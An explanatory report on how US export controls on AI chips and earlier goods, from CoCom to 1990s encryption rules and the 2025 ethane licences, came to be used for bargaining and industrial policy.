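# How AI chip export controls came to be used for bargaining and industrial policy

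## What chip export controls are and how to tell when their purpose has changed

An export control is a law or rule that forbids sending certain goods, software or technology abroad, or requires a government licence to do so. The United States uses several laws to control exports of weapons, nuclear materials and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson and Kerr, 2021) surveys these laws. Computer chips fall mainly under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces most of the rules.

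In October 2022 BIS restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips, the processors that train and run AI models. The stated reason was national security, to keep China from using advanced AI to modernise its armed forces. Since then, and especially since 2025, officials have used the same controls for other purposes, including trade bargaining and raising revenue. *Export Controls and U.S. Trade Policy*, an analysis in the online law and security journal Just Security, describes a shift from "a narrow national security tool to a broader trade policy instrument". This kind of change is usually called mission creep, the gradual use of a power for purposes other than the one that justified it. It is hard to tell whether the term fits here, because ordinary licensing already involves bargaining and Congress gave BIS a broad set of purposes from the start.

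### From control list to licence

BIS keeps the Commerce Control List, which gives each controlled item a classification number. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on that number, the destination, the buyer and the intended use. An AI chip's classification depends mainly on performance thresholds, which BIS first set in 2022.

An exporter who needs a licence applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Under *Part 750*, the bureau's regulation on processing applications, officials look at the item and its end use, judge the reliability of each party to the sale and review any available intelligence. Within nine days they approve the application, announce an intent to deny it, send it back or refer it to other departments, chiefly Defense, State and Energy. Each department then has 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. It must cite the statute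 and regulation behind any recommendation to deny. If it misses the deadline, it is treated as having no objection.

Departments often disagree about a sale, so the regulation includes an appeals process. A dispute goes first to an interagency Operating Committee, whose chair decides. A department that disagrees with the decision can appeal to an Advisory Committee on Export Policy, then to a review board under the Commerce Secretary, and finally to the President. The whole process is limited to 90 days, but the count pauses in several situations, such as while BIS checks a buyer's identity or asks a foreign government for assurances about how the buyer will use the goods.

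The licence review clock stops while BIS and the applicant negotiate. If BIS intends to deny an application, it must tell the applicant what changes, if any, would lead it to reconsider. It can also attach conditions to any licence it approves, and can later revoke the licence without notice. Some bargaining over terms is therefore normal, so a negotiated licence is little evidence that the controls' purpose has changed unless one knows what the bargaining was about.

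BIS can also act faster by writing to a single company to say that a product now needs a licence, even if the company shipped the same product without one the day before. Trade lawyers call these "is informed" letters. They take effect without a published rule, and BIS can withdraw them just as easily.

### Why Washington can control a chip made in Taiwan

Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, designs its processors in the United States, but the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them. A chip can therefore go from Taiwan to a buyer in Shanghai without entering the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can still regulate that sale under the foreign direct product rule, which extends US jurisdiction to some goods that foreign companies make abroad with American technology.

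The rule can bring a foreign-made item under US jurisdiction in two ways. The item may be the direct product of specified US technology or software, or it may come from a plant that is itself such a product or has a "major component" that is. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines a major component as equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. The rule can therefore cover many foreign-made items, since advanced chip factories everywhere depend on American tools and design software.

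AI chips have their own version of the rule. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, as in force in November 2024, a foreign-made chip came under American rules if it met two tests. The product test covered chips above the performance thresholds, and computers containing them, made by either of the two routes. The destination test was met if the seller had "knowledge" that the chip was going to a listed country, or to a company anywhere in the world with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The Shanghai sale meets both tests, which does not ban it but means that the ordinary questions about licences apply.

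The rule is effective because the chip industry has chokepoints, stages of the supply chain so concentrated that whoever controls them can cut others off. Chip design is one, and American companies lead it. Fabrication is another. TSMC makes Nvidia's leading processors and also does the advanced packaging that joins processor and memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) issued a rule aimed at packaging firms and foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs, to help them comply with the AI chip controls.

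Fabrication depends in turn on lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. Companies in the Netherlands and Japan make the most important ones. According to BIS, Japan added immersion lithography equipment, an advanced type, to its control list for all regions in July 2023, and the Netherlands did the same in September 2024. *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that controls on chipmaking equipment have in the near term kept China from producing much beyond the 7-nanometre generation. It also finds that they have pushed Chinese buyers towards Chinese suppliers, which Beijing had tried to do for decades with poor results.

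The remaining chokepoint is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. The main suppliers are the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added controls on some of this memory in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

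Allies own much of this chain, and the foreign direct product rule gives Washington leverage over them too. A policy brief from the think tank FDD (2026) describes a bill that would give countries such as Japan and the Netherlands 150 days to show progress in tightening their own controls. After that, the Commerce Department would use the rule to act unilaterally. Countries with no chip industry have even fewer options. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) puts the combined share of frontier AI computing power held by the United States and China at about ninety per cent. A government that can use these chokepoints to deny chips to a rival's army can use the same technical means to deny them to almost anyone, for any reason.

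### What Congress allowed

Limits on the reasons for export controls have to come from the law. In ECRA, part of the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, Congress declared that the United States should use export controls "only to the extent necessary" for two broad ends. The first is to restrict items that would add significantly to another country's "military potential" to the detriment of US national security. The second is to restrict items where necessary to "further significantly the foreign policy of the United States" or to meet its international obligations. A longer list of purposes follows, including stopping the spread of weapons of mass destruction, protecting human rights and strengthening the US defence industrial base.

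Congress treated technological leadership as a security matter in its own right, writing that national security requires the United States to "maintain its leadership in the science, technology, engineering, and manufacturing sectors". The act also requires the President to maintain that leadership when using the powers it grants. For every licence application, the U.S. Code requires BIS to assess whether the export would significantly harm the defence industrial base and to refuse the licence if it would.

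These purposes are so broad that a defender of almost any use of the controls can cite some text in support. A trade negotiation is foreign policy, and keeping data centres at home might count as protecting technological leadership. On this reading, the purpose of the controls has not expanded, because it was always broad.

Critics can also cite the statute. Its passage on leadership says that leadership requires American companies to be competitive in world markets, and that the government must keep evaluating its controls to avoid damaging that leadership. Congress seems to have been thinking at least as much about the harm controls do to American industry as about the help they might give it. The statute also says that unilateral controls on goods widely available from foreign sources should be limited to protecting "specific" security and foreign policy interests, and that BIS may use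 its authority "only in furtherance of all of the objectives" in the policy statement. Read literally, that last requirement would probably rule out many existing controls, because the objectives include transparency and coordination with other countries.

The law bars the government from charging a fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a licence application. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) discusses a legal dispute that includes whether this ban also covers a payment in return for the licence itself.

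Much of the argument over mission creep mixes the legal question of whether Congress permitted a use with the question of whether the government still uses a particular control for the reason it gave when it imposed it. A control can be lawful under ECRA even if the government no longer uses it for its original purpose. In CSIS's *Export Controls*, the trade lawyer Thomas Howell objects to the chip controls mostly on the second ground. Howell accepts that they began with narrow security concerns but argues that later changes served revenue, industrial policy and trade bargaining. According to Just Security, allied governments had already come to doubt the security case for American controls on China's chip industry and to suspect that commercial rivalry was behind it.

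### Four signs of a changed purpose

Motives are hard to prove, and officials usually have several. Four outward signs are easier to check against the record.

A control's purpose may have changed if its stated aim widens, with officials justifying it by one danger and later defending it, or a stricter version of it, by another. The first Trump administration restricted sales to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, on the ground that it was diverting American technology to Iran. According to Just Security, the rationale then shifted to the possibility that Chinese intelligence services could put back doors in Huawei's networks around the world, and much harsher restrictions followed. This is a mild case because both reasons concern security, and sometimes an aim widens because the danger has grown. A wider aim is stronger evidence of a changed purpose when the new aim is economic.

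A control may also cover countries or goods with little link to the stated threat. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the United States and its partners controlled exports of parts that weapons factories could use, but also of Gucci and Versace bags and clothes, which had no military value. They restricted these luxury goods to make Russian and Belarusian elites uncomfortable, an aim that governments more often pursue through sanctions.

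Licence conditions can also indicate whether a control's purpose has changed. If the concern is diversion, meaning the movement of a legally exported chip to a buyer or country not authorised to have it, it makes sense to require that the chip stay in a named building or that the buyer admit inspectors. Requiring the buyer to invest in the United States, or the seller to hand over part of the revenue, does not address that concern, because neither makes the chip less useful to a hostile army.

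The remaining sign is that the government imposes or lifts a control to get an unrelated concession. A control is leverage if the government would lift it in return for a lower tariff or a shipment of something else, rather than because the danger had passed. This happened before the chip controls. Transport Topics' *Export Controls Now on the Table in China Trade Talks* recounts that in 2018, during trade talks, President Trump lifted a ban on sales to the Chinese company ZTE at President Xi Jinping's personal request. Trump's public explanation was "Too many jobs in China lost".

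### Forty days of ethane

The clearest example of exchange involves ethane, a gas that companies extract from natural gas and sell mainly as a raw material for plastics. China took 47 per cent of American ethane exports in 2024, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *EIA forecasts new export licensing requirements will reduce U.S. ethane exports* (2025), and exporters needed no licence to send it there until May 2025.

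On 23 May 2025 BIS sent an "is informed" letter to Enterprise Products Partners, a Texas company that runs one of the two terminals shipping ethane to China. According to the company's *Form 8-K* (2025), it now needed a licence for any sale of ethane or butane involving a party in China, because BIS saw an "unacceptable risk" of military use. BIS soon dropped the requirement for butane. On 3 June it gave notice that it intended to deny licences for three cargoes of ethane totalling about 2.2 million barrels, as the company reported in *BIS Issues Notice of Intent to Deny Applications for Licenses* (2025). By mid-June seven of the largest ethane carriers, nearly a quarter of the world's fleet, were stalled along the Gulf Coast.

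Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes BIS, gave a different reason on television after talks in London in June. China had been holding back magnets, he said, and so "we put on our countermeasures", in an interview reported by Goldman in *If you annoy Trump, he can annoy you back equally*. One of his examples was ethane, which is used to make plastic ("No ethane, no plastic"). In April, China had responded to American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets, cars and jet engines. It had agreed in Geneva in May to ease those restrictions, but Washington thought it was stalling.

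The way the control ended fits that account. Around 25 June BIS let companies load ethane and sail it to Chinese ports but not unload it, which makes more sense as a way to hold the cargo until China delivered the rare earths than as a way to prevent military use. Bloomberg's *US Allows Ethane Cargoes to Sail to China But Not Discharge* (2025) described the curbs as leverage in the trade talks. *Lutnick says U.S.-China trade truce signed, 10 deals imminent* (Dlouhy, Leinz and Mathieu, 2025) reports that a day or so later Lutnick promised that "we'll take down our countermeasures" once the rare earths arrived. On 2 July, forty days after the first letter, the exporters disclosed that BIS had withdrawn the requirement, according to Bloomberg's *US Lifts Rules for Ethane Exports to China, Producers Say* (2025). Nobody had announced any change in the risk that the Chinese military would use the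 ethane.

Critics of the ethane control disagree with the evidence on how easily Chinese plants could replace the ethane they lost. Just Security calls ethane widely available from other sources. The economist Philip Luck, a former Biden administration official, argues in CSIS's *U.S.-China Trade Talks in London* (2025) that Chinese plants would switch to naphtha, another feedstock, and lose at most 5 to 6 per cent of their capacity to make ethylene, the main ingredient of many plastics. But the Energy Information Administration, citing the trade publisher Argus, reported that Chinese plants able to run only on ethane had already shut down because they had no other imports. The control therefore did hurt some Chinese companies, but the harm fell on petrochemicals, and Luck's judgement that ethane has minimal military uses does not depend on the size of that harm.

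What BIS did could be defended on the grounds that American weapons makers also need rare earths, so pressing China to release them could count as national security, or at least as foreign policy under ECRA. But that would justify a different control from the one BIS described to Enterprise, which was based on what China's military might do with the gas.

Lutnick's countermeasures also included curbs on jet engines and chip design software, so controls on part of the semiconductor supply chain were already being negotiated. The administration left the most powerful AI chips out of the negotiation and kept its restrictions on them in June 2025, arguing that they would be a security threat in Chinese hands.

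## CoCom: the Western embargo on the Soviet bloc, 1949–1994

American officials bargained with export controls long before they held up ethane cargoes. For most of the Cold War, the United States and its allies used an informal body in Paris, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), to keep common lists of goods they would not sell to communist countries. *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, a ChinaTalk newsletter article, treats today's restrictions on AI chips as a continuation of that policy. CoCom lasted more than forty years, and its members disagreed about its purpose for much of that time.

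### How the committee worked

The United States, Britain and France planned CoCom in 1949, and it began work on 1 January 1950 with seven members. West Germany joined that year and Japan in 1953. CoCom had no treaty, and its members had no legal duty to obey its decisions. In *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (1979) doubted that a written agreement had ever existed. Members kept the proceedings secret, partly because some governments might have had to leave if their voters had learned more about them.

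CoCom kept three lists, covering munitions, nuclear materials and industrial goods. Members rarely argued over the first two. The industrial list covered dual-use goods such as computers, jet engines and air traffic control equipment, and members agreed not to sell the most sensitive of these without the committee's permission. A company that wanted to make such a sale went to its own government, which could ask CoCom for an exception.

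Every member had to agree to an exception, so any of them could block one. In practice, the United States was nearly always the one that did. In 1977 CoCom turned down 31 of 1,087 requests, and the United States had objected to 30 of those 31. American companies also made the most requests that year, 419, largely because they led the world in computers.

The allies accepted this arrangement at first because they needed American money. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, while Western Europe's entire trade with Eastern Europe came to about $1.8 billion. With the Battle Act of 1951, the United States threatened to end aid to any country that sold restricted goods to the communist bloc, but it never did so. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid, and the allies had less reason to defer to American views about what to control.

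### Military denial or economic warfare

Those views differed from the start. One approach was to withhold only goods that would help an enemy's armed forces. The other, economic warfare, was to weaken the enemy's whole economy. In *'Economic Warfare' and 'Strategic Goods'* (1991), the historian Tor Egil Førland explains that the first tends to grow into the second because very few commodities are useless in a war. The embargoes of both world wars, he points out, ended up covering almost everything. He argues that Western governments should logically have cut off all trade if they really believed the Kremlin was bent on aggressive expansion. Western European governments did not, probably because they feared the political and economic consequences.

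The embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War. It fell to 170 in 1954 and 118 in 1958, then settled at around 150. These figures are researchers' estimates, since CoCom never published its list.

The dispute was sharpest over China. In November 1950 Troy Perkins, a State Department official, wrote that the existing controls on China fell short of "all-out American economic warfare", which would require a complete embargo. He also worried about the strain on Britain and France, according to ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for a Constrained America*. The United States soon imposed a complete embargo, but its allies would not go that far. They set up a China Committee, ChinCom, which restricted the export of more goods to China than CoCom did to the Soviet Union. Officials called this gap the "China differential".

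After the fighting in Korea stopped, the "China differential", the extra controls on trade with China, made little military sense because China could get many of the goods through other countries. The CIA's *The Economic Importance of the Abolition of Multilateral Differential Trade Controls* (June 1957) estimated that ending the differential would save China up to $35 million a year in transport costs and premiums on clandestine purchases, but would not greatly improve its access to goods. By that estimate, the extra controls mostly made China's imports more expensive, which is closer to economic warfare than to military denial.

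Britain, Japan, France and West Germany pressed hardest to end the differential. The CIA thought trading interests were behind much of the pressure, though these governments also objected on principle to treating China more harshly than the Soviet Union. China also put pressure on Japan by withholding coal and iron ore, much as it later withheld rare earths from the United States. In May 1957 Washington accepted a compromise, but Britain rejected it and announced on 30 May that it would use the same lists for China and the Soviet Union. Lord Rea told the House of Lords that many people had been puzzled that goods eligible for Russia were not eligible for China (Hansard, 1957). The differential ended that year, although the United States kept its own embargo on China.

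### Détente and its end

CoCom became more permissive in the 1970s as relations with Moscow improved. The value of the exceptions it approved rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, and computers made up most of the total. The CIA's *COCOM Book Cable*, a summary from the early 1980s, attributes the loosening partly to the allies' wish for trade. It also notes that Soviet factories could now make more of the controlled goods and that countries outside CoCom could supply others. These last two are good reasons to drop a control even if its purpose has not changed.

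The United States also used its own export licences to send political messages. In 1978 President Carter made energy equipment licensing a routine matter for the National Security Council, because officials considered it a "flexible foreign policy tool", according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). That July Carter stopped the American company Sperry-Univac from selling a computer to TASS, the Soviet news agency, but he reversed the decision in April 1979. West German officials told the Office of Technology Assessment that licensing decisions should not depend on the current state of human rights in the Soviet Union.

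The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 ended the permissive period. The United States adopted a presumption of denial for technology used to make oil and gas exploration equipment, and it tried to tighten CoCom's lists again in the 1982–83 review.

### The Siberian pipeline

The biggest dispute was over a 3,000-mile gas pipeline that the Soviet Union was building from Siberia. The allies did not regard it as a CoCom matter. The pipeline would triple Soviet gas exports to Western Europe, and the Soviet Union needed European equipment and credit to build it. According to *Soviet Gas Pipeline* (Hardt and Gold, 1982), an issue brief for Congress, the Reagan administration objected that the gas would make NATO allies vulnerable to a cut-off in a crisis and could earn Moscow as much as $11.1 billion a year in hard currency, which would pay for Western technology.

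However, President Reagan gave another reason when he restricted sales of oil and gas equipment on 30 December 1981. The Polish government had declared martial law two weeks earlier, and Reagan held the Soviet Union responsible. The ban stopped General Electric from supplying rotors for the compressors that would push gas along the pipeline. But a French company, Alsthom-Atlantique, could make the same rotors under a General Electric licence. On 18 June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to American companies' foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies that used American licences. The White House (1982) said the aim "has been and continues to be to advance reconciliation in Poland". Washington now controls foreign-made chips in a similar way, through the foreign direct product rule.

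The State Department had opposed this extension in February. According to *Clarification of the Scope of the December 30 1981 Sanctions* (1982), a government agenda paper, one reason was that the United States was still trying to persuade its allies to adopt similar measures. But the allies wanted to depend less on OPEC oil, and Soviet pipeline orders might be worth $10–15 billion to industries in recession. The European Community's foreign ministers said the extension broke international law.

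European governments then ordered companies to defy it. France used a 1959 requisition law to make Dresser France, a subsidiary of a Texas company, deliver its compressors. Britain ordered four companies to honour their contracts. When the shipments left, Washington barred two French companies from receiving any American goods or technology. Its penalties on Italian, British and West German companies covered only oil and gas equipment.

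By November 1982 both sides wanted to end the dispute. The National Security Council's minutes, *NSC Meeting regarding the Allied Agreement on East-West Trade and Poland-related Sanctions* (1982), show senior officials discussing what they could get for lifting the ban. Secretary of State George Shultz had negotiated a paper in which the allies promised to strengthen CoCom, coordinate export credit and sign no new Soviet gas contracts while they studied alternatives. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger called most of it "an agreement to consider an agreement" and wanted to keep some sanctions as leverage until the studies produced firm commitments. Commerce Secretary Malcolm Baldrige wanted to lift them all, because Alsthom would otherwise take General Electric's business. Shultz added that the Soviets would finish the pipeline anyway, and that the sanctions would look like a failure if they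 were still in place when that happened.

Reagan lifted both the December and June measures. In a letter to Margaret Thatcher, Reagan (1982) called the agreement "a victory for the Western Alliance". Conditions in Poland had not improved, and Weinberger told the meeting that they were getting worse. The White House's *East-West Economic Relations and Poland-Related Sanctions* (1982), the directive that recorded the decision, maintained that a united economic policy would do more for Poland than the sanctions had. The administration may have believed this, but the concessions Reagan accepted concerned gas, credit and technology, the same issues it had raised in objecting to the pipeline before martial law.

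This looks much like the ethane case, in that the government gave one reason for a control and lifted it in return for something else. But here Washington was using the control mainly against its own allies, and it still wanted them to adopt a tougher policy towards the Soviet Union. American industry did not gain from the control either. Washington refused General Electric a licence to export $175 million of parts, and Japan let Komatsu sell pipelaying machines similar to the ones that Caterpillar could no longer export.

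### Toshiba and Kongsberg

The Toshiba–Kongsberg affair began with a clear breach of CoCom's rules. In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company just over half owned by the electronics group Toshiba, agreed to sell the Soviet Union four two-storey milling machines for $17.4 million. The machines could shape propellers thirty feet across. CoCom prohibited the sale of machine tools that could cut along three or more independent axes. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) describes how the sellers evaded this rule. The machines had nine axes, but Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that they had two. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computer controls and described them as equipment for simpler machines. Four smaller milling machines followed in 1983, and all eight went to Leningrad, where the Soviets used them to make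 submarine propellers.

Smoother propellers make submarines quieter and harder to find. Critics of the sale alleged that it had made Soviet submarines twenty times quieter and had cost the US Navy between $1 billion and $100 billion. That range is too wide to be a useful estimate, and King's College London considers the true cost difficult to determine. Toshiba argued that the Soviets already had comparable French equipment. Norwegian police later found that French, British, Italian and West German companies had sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. These sales make it hard to tell how much of the damage Toshiba's eight machines caused, but they are also evidence that the leak was serious.

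When the sale became public in 1987, members of Congress proposed to ban imports from the whole Toshiba group, which had annual sales of $13 billion, and one member smashed a Toshiba radio in public. The Reagan administration opposed mandatory sanctions. The Office of Management and Budget's *Department of State Position Papers on Mandatory Trade Sanctions* (1987) argued that such sanctions would expose the United States to retaliation and make allies less willing to cooperate on controls. Japan had already barred Toshiba Machine from trading with the Soviet bloc for a year and raised the maximum prison sentence for violations from three years to five. Norway was also preparing a stricter law.

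Congress put a milder version into the Omnibus Trade and Competitiveness Act of 1988. The White House's *Executive Order 12661* (1988) banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg Trading, a Kongsberg subsidiary, for three years. The parent companies lost only their federal contracts, with some exceptions. Norway had announced the closure of Kongsberg Trading more than a year earlier, so that part of the import ban had little effect. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Still Exports to U.S. Despite Ban* (1988) reported that Toshiba Machine kept shipping millions of dollars of machinery to the United States for four months after Reagan signed the act, because the White House had not yet published the regulations.

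An import ban might deter other companies from lying to their governments, for fear of losing the American market, though it does nothing directly to keep machine tools out of Soviet hands. It was also a convenient punishment for a Congress that was angry about Japanese imports and already writing a trade bill. But the final ban spared Toshiba's consumer goods, which suggests that protectionism was not the main motive, at least for the version that became law.

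### Suspicions of commercial motives

Many allied officials already suspected that CoCom served American business. When the Office of Technology Assessment interviewed officials and executives in West Germany, France and Japan for its 1979 study, the French were the most outspoken. Much French technology contained American parts or know-how, so French companies often needed Washington's permission to export it. The French interviewees complained that American officials could delay French sales while American companies supplied the same customers through European subsidiaries.

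Europeans also remembered cases in which the United States was suspected of opposing sales to help its own companies. In 1962 it pressed its allies to stop selling large steel pipe for the Friendship oil pipeline from the Soviet Union to Eastern Europe. It went through NATO because it knew that Britain would refuse in CoCom. West Germany made its companies cancel contracts they had already signed, and many Europeans concluded that the real purpose was to protect American oil companies from cheap Soviet oil. In 1975 the United States objected to a West German nuclear plant planned for Kaliningrad, citing the lack of international inspections. Some speculated that it wanted to help Westinghouse, which was reportedly interested in the Soviet deal.

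None of this proves a commercial motive. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that its interviews were impressionistic and that the charges might be entirely unfounded. Britain had also objected to the Kaliningrad plant. In the TASS case, some Europeans thought that Washington had held up the licence until foreign competitors lost interest, but a French company won the contract. American executives believed that CoCom favoured their European and Japanese rivals, whose governments read the rules more loosely. There is much better evidence that the allies were suspicious than that their suspicions were correct, but suspicion alone made them less willing to cooperate. Allied governments have raised similar doubts about American chip controls.

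CoCom's defenders replied that it worked. Some argued that without it the Soviet Union, which had relied on Western technology for most of its breakthroughs, would have been a more formidable military opponent. In *Economic Containment*, the political scientist Michael Mastanduno treats the members' cooperation as effective and examines how they achieved it. But when the Office of Technology Assessment asked officials in Europe and Japan whether things would be different without CoCom, they generally answered "yes, but not much", saying that their governments would restrict military technology anyway.

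Western export controls worked better on some goods than on others. The Soviet Union could not import Western computers on a large scale, and its allies' factories spent years copying Western designs. The Soviets had to find companies willing to lie about the milling machines to get them, which suggests that they had no easy substitute. Controls on pipes and turbines did much less. The 1962 pipe embargo delayed the Friendship pipeline by about a year and led the Soviets to expand their own pipe industry. After the 1982 turbine controls, they started building their own turbines within months.

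### From CoCom to Wassenaar

The collapse of the Soviet bloc removed the threat that had held CoCom together. Wallerstein and Snyder, in *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy*, a history up to 1989, judged that the policy had reached a "critical watershed" and could not stay effective for long without adapting. Førland recommended in 1991 that CoCom's members embargo only arms and goods with mainly military uses, but keep the committee for as long as NATO existed. The members dissolved CoCom on 31 March 1994.

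Many of the old restrictions stayed in national law until 1996, when the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom. Wassenaar members also keep common lists of arms and dual-use goods, but each government decides for itself what to license, and none can veto another's sale. The arrangement names no target country. Russia, a founding member, can block new controls because changes to the lists need every member's consent. The United States could not count on Wassenaar to restrict chipmaking equipment for China after 2022, so it had to persuade Japan and the Netherlands separately.

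## Encryption export rules in the 1990s

When CoCom's members dissolved the committee in 1994, the United States still had most encryption software on the same export list as weapons. Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key, in effect a long secret number, can read it. By the mid-1990s, American companies wanted to build encryption into browsers and office programs for customers around the world. The Clinton administration used the export rules to slow this down, and then to persuade companies to give the government a way to read encrypted messages.

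### Why software counted as a munition

The State Department's US Munitions List covered almost any product that could keep information secret. Officials reasoned that an enemy could use American encryption to hide its plans, or study it to learn how American security products worked. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) is the most thorough account of the rules. Thirteen of the sixteen experts on the committee that wrote it had clearance to see classified evidence.

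The choice of list made a large difference to exporters. The Commerce Department, which ran the list for dual-use goods, had to decide within 120 days and could refuse a licence only on specific grounds. The State Department had no deadline and could refuse on very general grounds, and exporters could not challenge its decisions in court.

The munitions label also subjected encryption to policies that had little to do with codebreaking. When an American bank wanted encryption for a branch in China, the State Department delayed the export because of China's human rights record, and a Swiss firm won the contract. The State Department sometimes refused licences that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, was willing to grant.

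The National Research Council concluded that the main purposes of the controls were to delay the spread of strong encryption abroad and to let the government monitor and influence the commercial development of encryption. The second purpose is unusual for an export control because American companies sold much the same products at home.

### What 40 bits meant

In 1992 the government agreed with a software trade association to move some mass-market programs to the Commerce Department's list if their secret keys were no longer than 40 bits. A bit is a 0 or 1, so a 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. An attacker can try them all in turn, which is called a brute-force search. The usual commercial alternative was the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a government-approved cipher with 56-bit keys. Each added bit doubles the number of keys to try, so a brute-force search of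 DES keys takes 2^16, or 65,536, times as long.

In the summer of 1995, a French researcher broke a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. In January 1996, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also took eight days to break one, using a single $83,000 graphics computer. That machine could have tried every 40-bit key in about fifteen days. At that rate, trying every 56-bit key would have taken almost 2,700 years.

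This overstates how safe 56 bits was, because an attacker could use many machines at once or build one designed for the task. Computers were also doubling in speed about every eighteen months, enough to offset sixteen extra bits in 24 years. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for about $250,000 that could find a 56-bit key in a few days.

The 1992 agreement also limited the public keys that two computers use to agree on a secret key to 512 bits. Public keys have to be much longer than secret keys because mathematical shortcuts make them easier to break. The National Research Council thought about 1,024 bits would be appropriate even for protecting a 56-bit key. It also found no analytical basis for the 40-bit limit, which it thought was probably a political compromise.

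### The government's case

The United States had good reasons to want to read other countries' messages. Decoded Japanese signals helped the US Navy win the Battle of Midway in 1942. In 1988 President Reagan disclosed decoded Iraqi military messages to prove that Iraq had used poison gas against the Kurds. After seeing classified assessments, the National Research Council found that intercepted communications were still producing useful intelligence on a wide range of subjects.

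Even weak encryption could hinder surveillance if enough people used it. Suppose one intercepted message in a thousand is interesting. If most messages are unencrypted, analysts can skim them quickly and save their codebreaking for the interesting one. If every message is encrypted, they have to break all thousand to find it. The government therefore had reason to worry about encryption that was on by default in popular software, even if the NSA could break any single message.

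Police had a separate concern about wiretaps. American judges approved only about 1,000 wiretap orders a year, but the FBI credited wiretaps with stopping a Chicago gang's plan to shoot down an airliner. The FBI's director, Louis Freeh, warned that criminals' calls would soon become indecipherable. He also said that encrypted files had already made it harder to investigate a plot in the Philippines to blow up an American airliner and kill the Pope. However, the committee found that criminals' use of encrypted calls had not yet been a significant problem. The police case therefore depended mostly on a forecast, unlike the intelligence case, which was about an ability that the government already had and could lose.

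The National Research Council concluded that the controls had slowed the worldwide use of encryption, although use was also limited because few people anywhere were interested in it yet. Critics pointed to a survey that had found 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996, but most were separate security programs, which were less convenient than encryption built into ordinary software. Few foreign companies sold software with encryption built in. The controls could not keep encryption from major powers, which made their own ciphers.

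### One version for everyone

No law limited the encryption Americans could use in the United States, but many of them got the export version. Netscape offered its browser as a download with 40-bit encryption and sold a boxed version with keys of up to 128 bits. The download was more convenient, so far more Americans used it. Microsoft planned to ship Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit encryption module. American customers could replace it with a stronger one, but the committee expected that many would not.

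American technology companies made about half their sales abroad, so they had a strong reason to design products they could export. Writing a second version with longer keys cost relatively little, but marketing and supporting two versions cost much more. The National Research Council found that export controls pushed major companies towards a "lowest common denominator" product that they could sell at home and abroad.

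The FBI told the committee in writing that the controls might well have slowed the spread of encryption inside the United States. This helped the FBI, whose wiretaps were mostly domestic. It does not prove that officials wrote the export rules to weaken encryption at home, but by 1995 they knew the rules had this effect and were openly trying to change what American companies built.

### The Clipper chip

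In April 1993 the administration proposed a chip called Clipper for encrypting telephone calls. Officials saw three choices: let unbreakable encryption spread, promote weak encryption that would leave everyone exposed, or promote strong encryption for which the government could obtain a spare key. They chose the last, which they called key escrow.

The manufacturer would give each chip its own permanent key. The government would split a copy in two and keep one part at an office in the Commerce Department and the other at an office in the Treasury. During a call, the chip would send its serial number and the key for that call, both encrypted. Police with a court order could read the serial number, collect the two parts of the chip's key and use them to recover the key for the call. The protection was strong against anyone else, because Clipper's 80-bit keys would take about 17 million times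 as long to search as 56-bit keys.

The NSA designed the system, but it was meant for the police, and administration officials told the committee that it was more or less irrelevant to foreign intelligence. The government could not compel private buyers to use it, and few did. By early 1996 AT&T had sold at most 15,000 of its secure telephone devices, some of which did not contain the chip, according to the National Research Council.

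In August 1995 the administration offered to ease export rules for software with encryption keys of up to 64 bits if an approved party held spare keys. The rules were meant mainly to protect foreign intelligence gathering, but the administration was now using them to promote a spare-key system it had first designed for the police.

### The 1996 bargain

The National Research Council recommended in 1996 that the government relax the export controls without abolishing them. It wanted companies to be able to export 56-bit DES products easily if they gave the government confidential technical details. It did not make key escrow a condition, and it opposed any law against using encryption within the United States.

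On 1 October 1996 the administration announced that companies could export 56-bit encryption products for two years if they committed to develop key escrow, which it now called "key recovery". The privacy group EPIC's *key recovery* describes the plan as the latest of several offers to relax export rules in return for such commitments.

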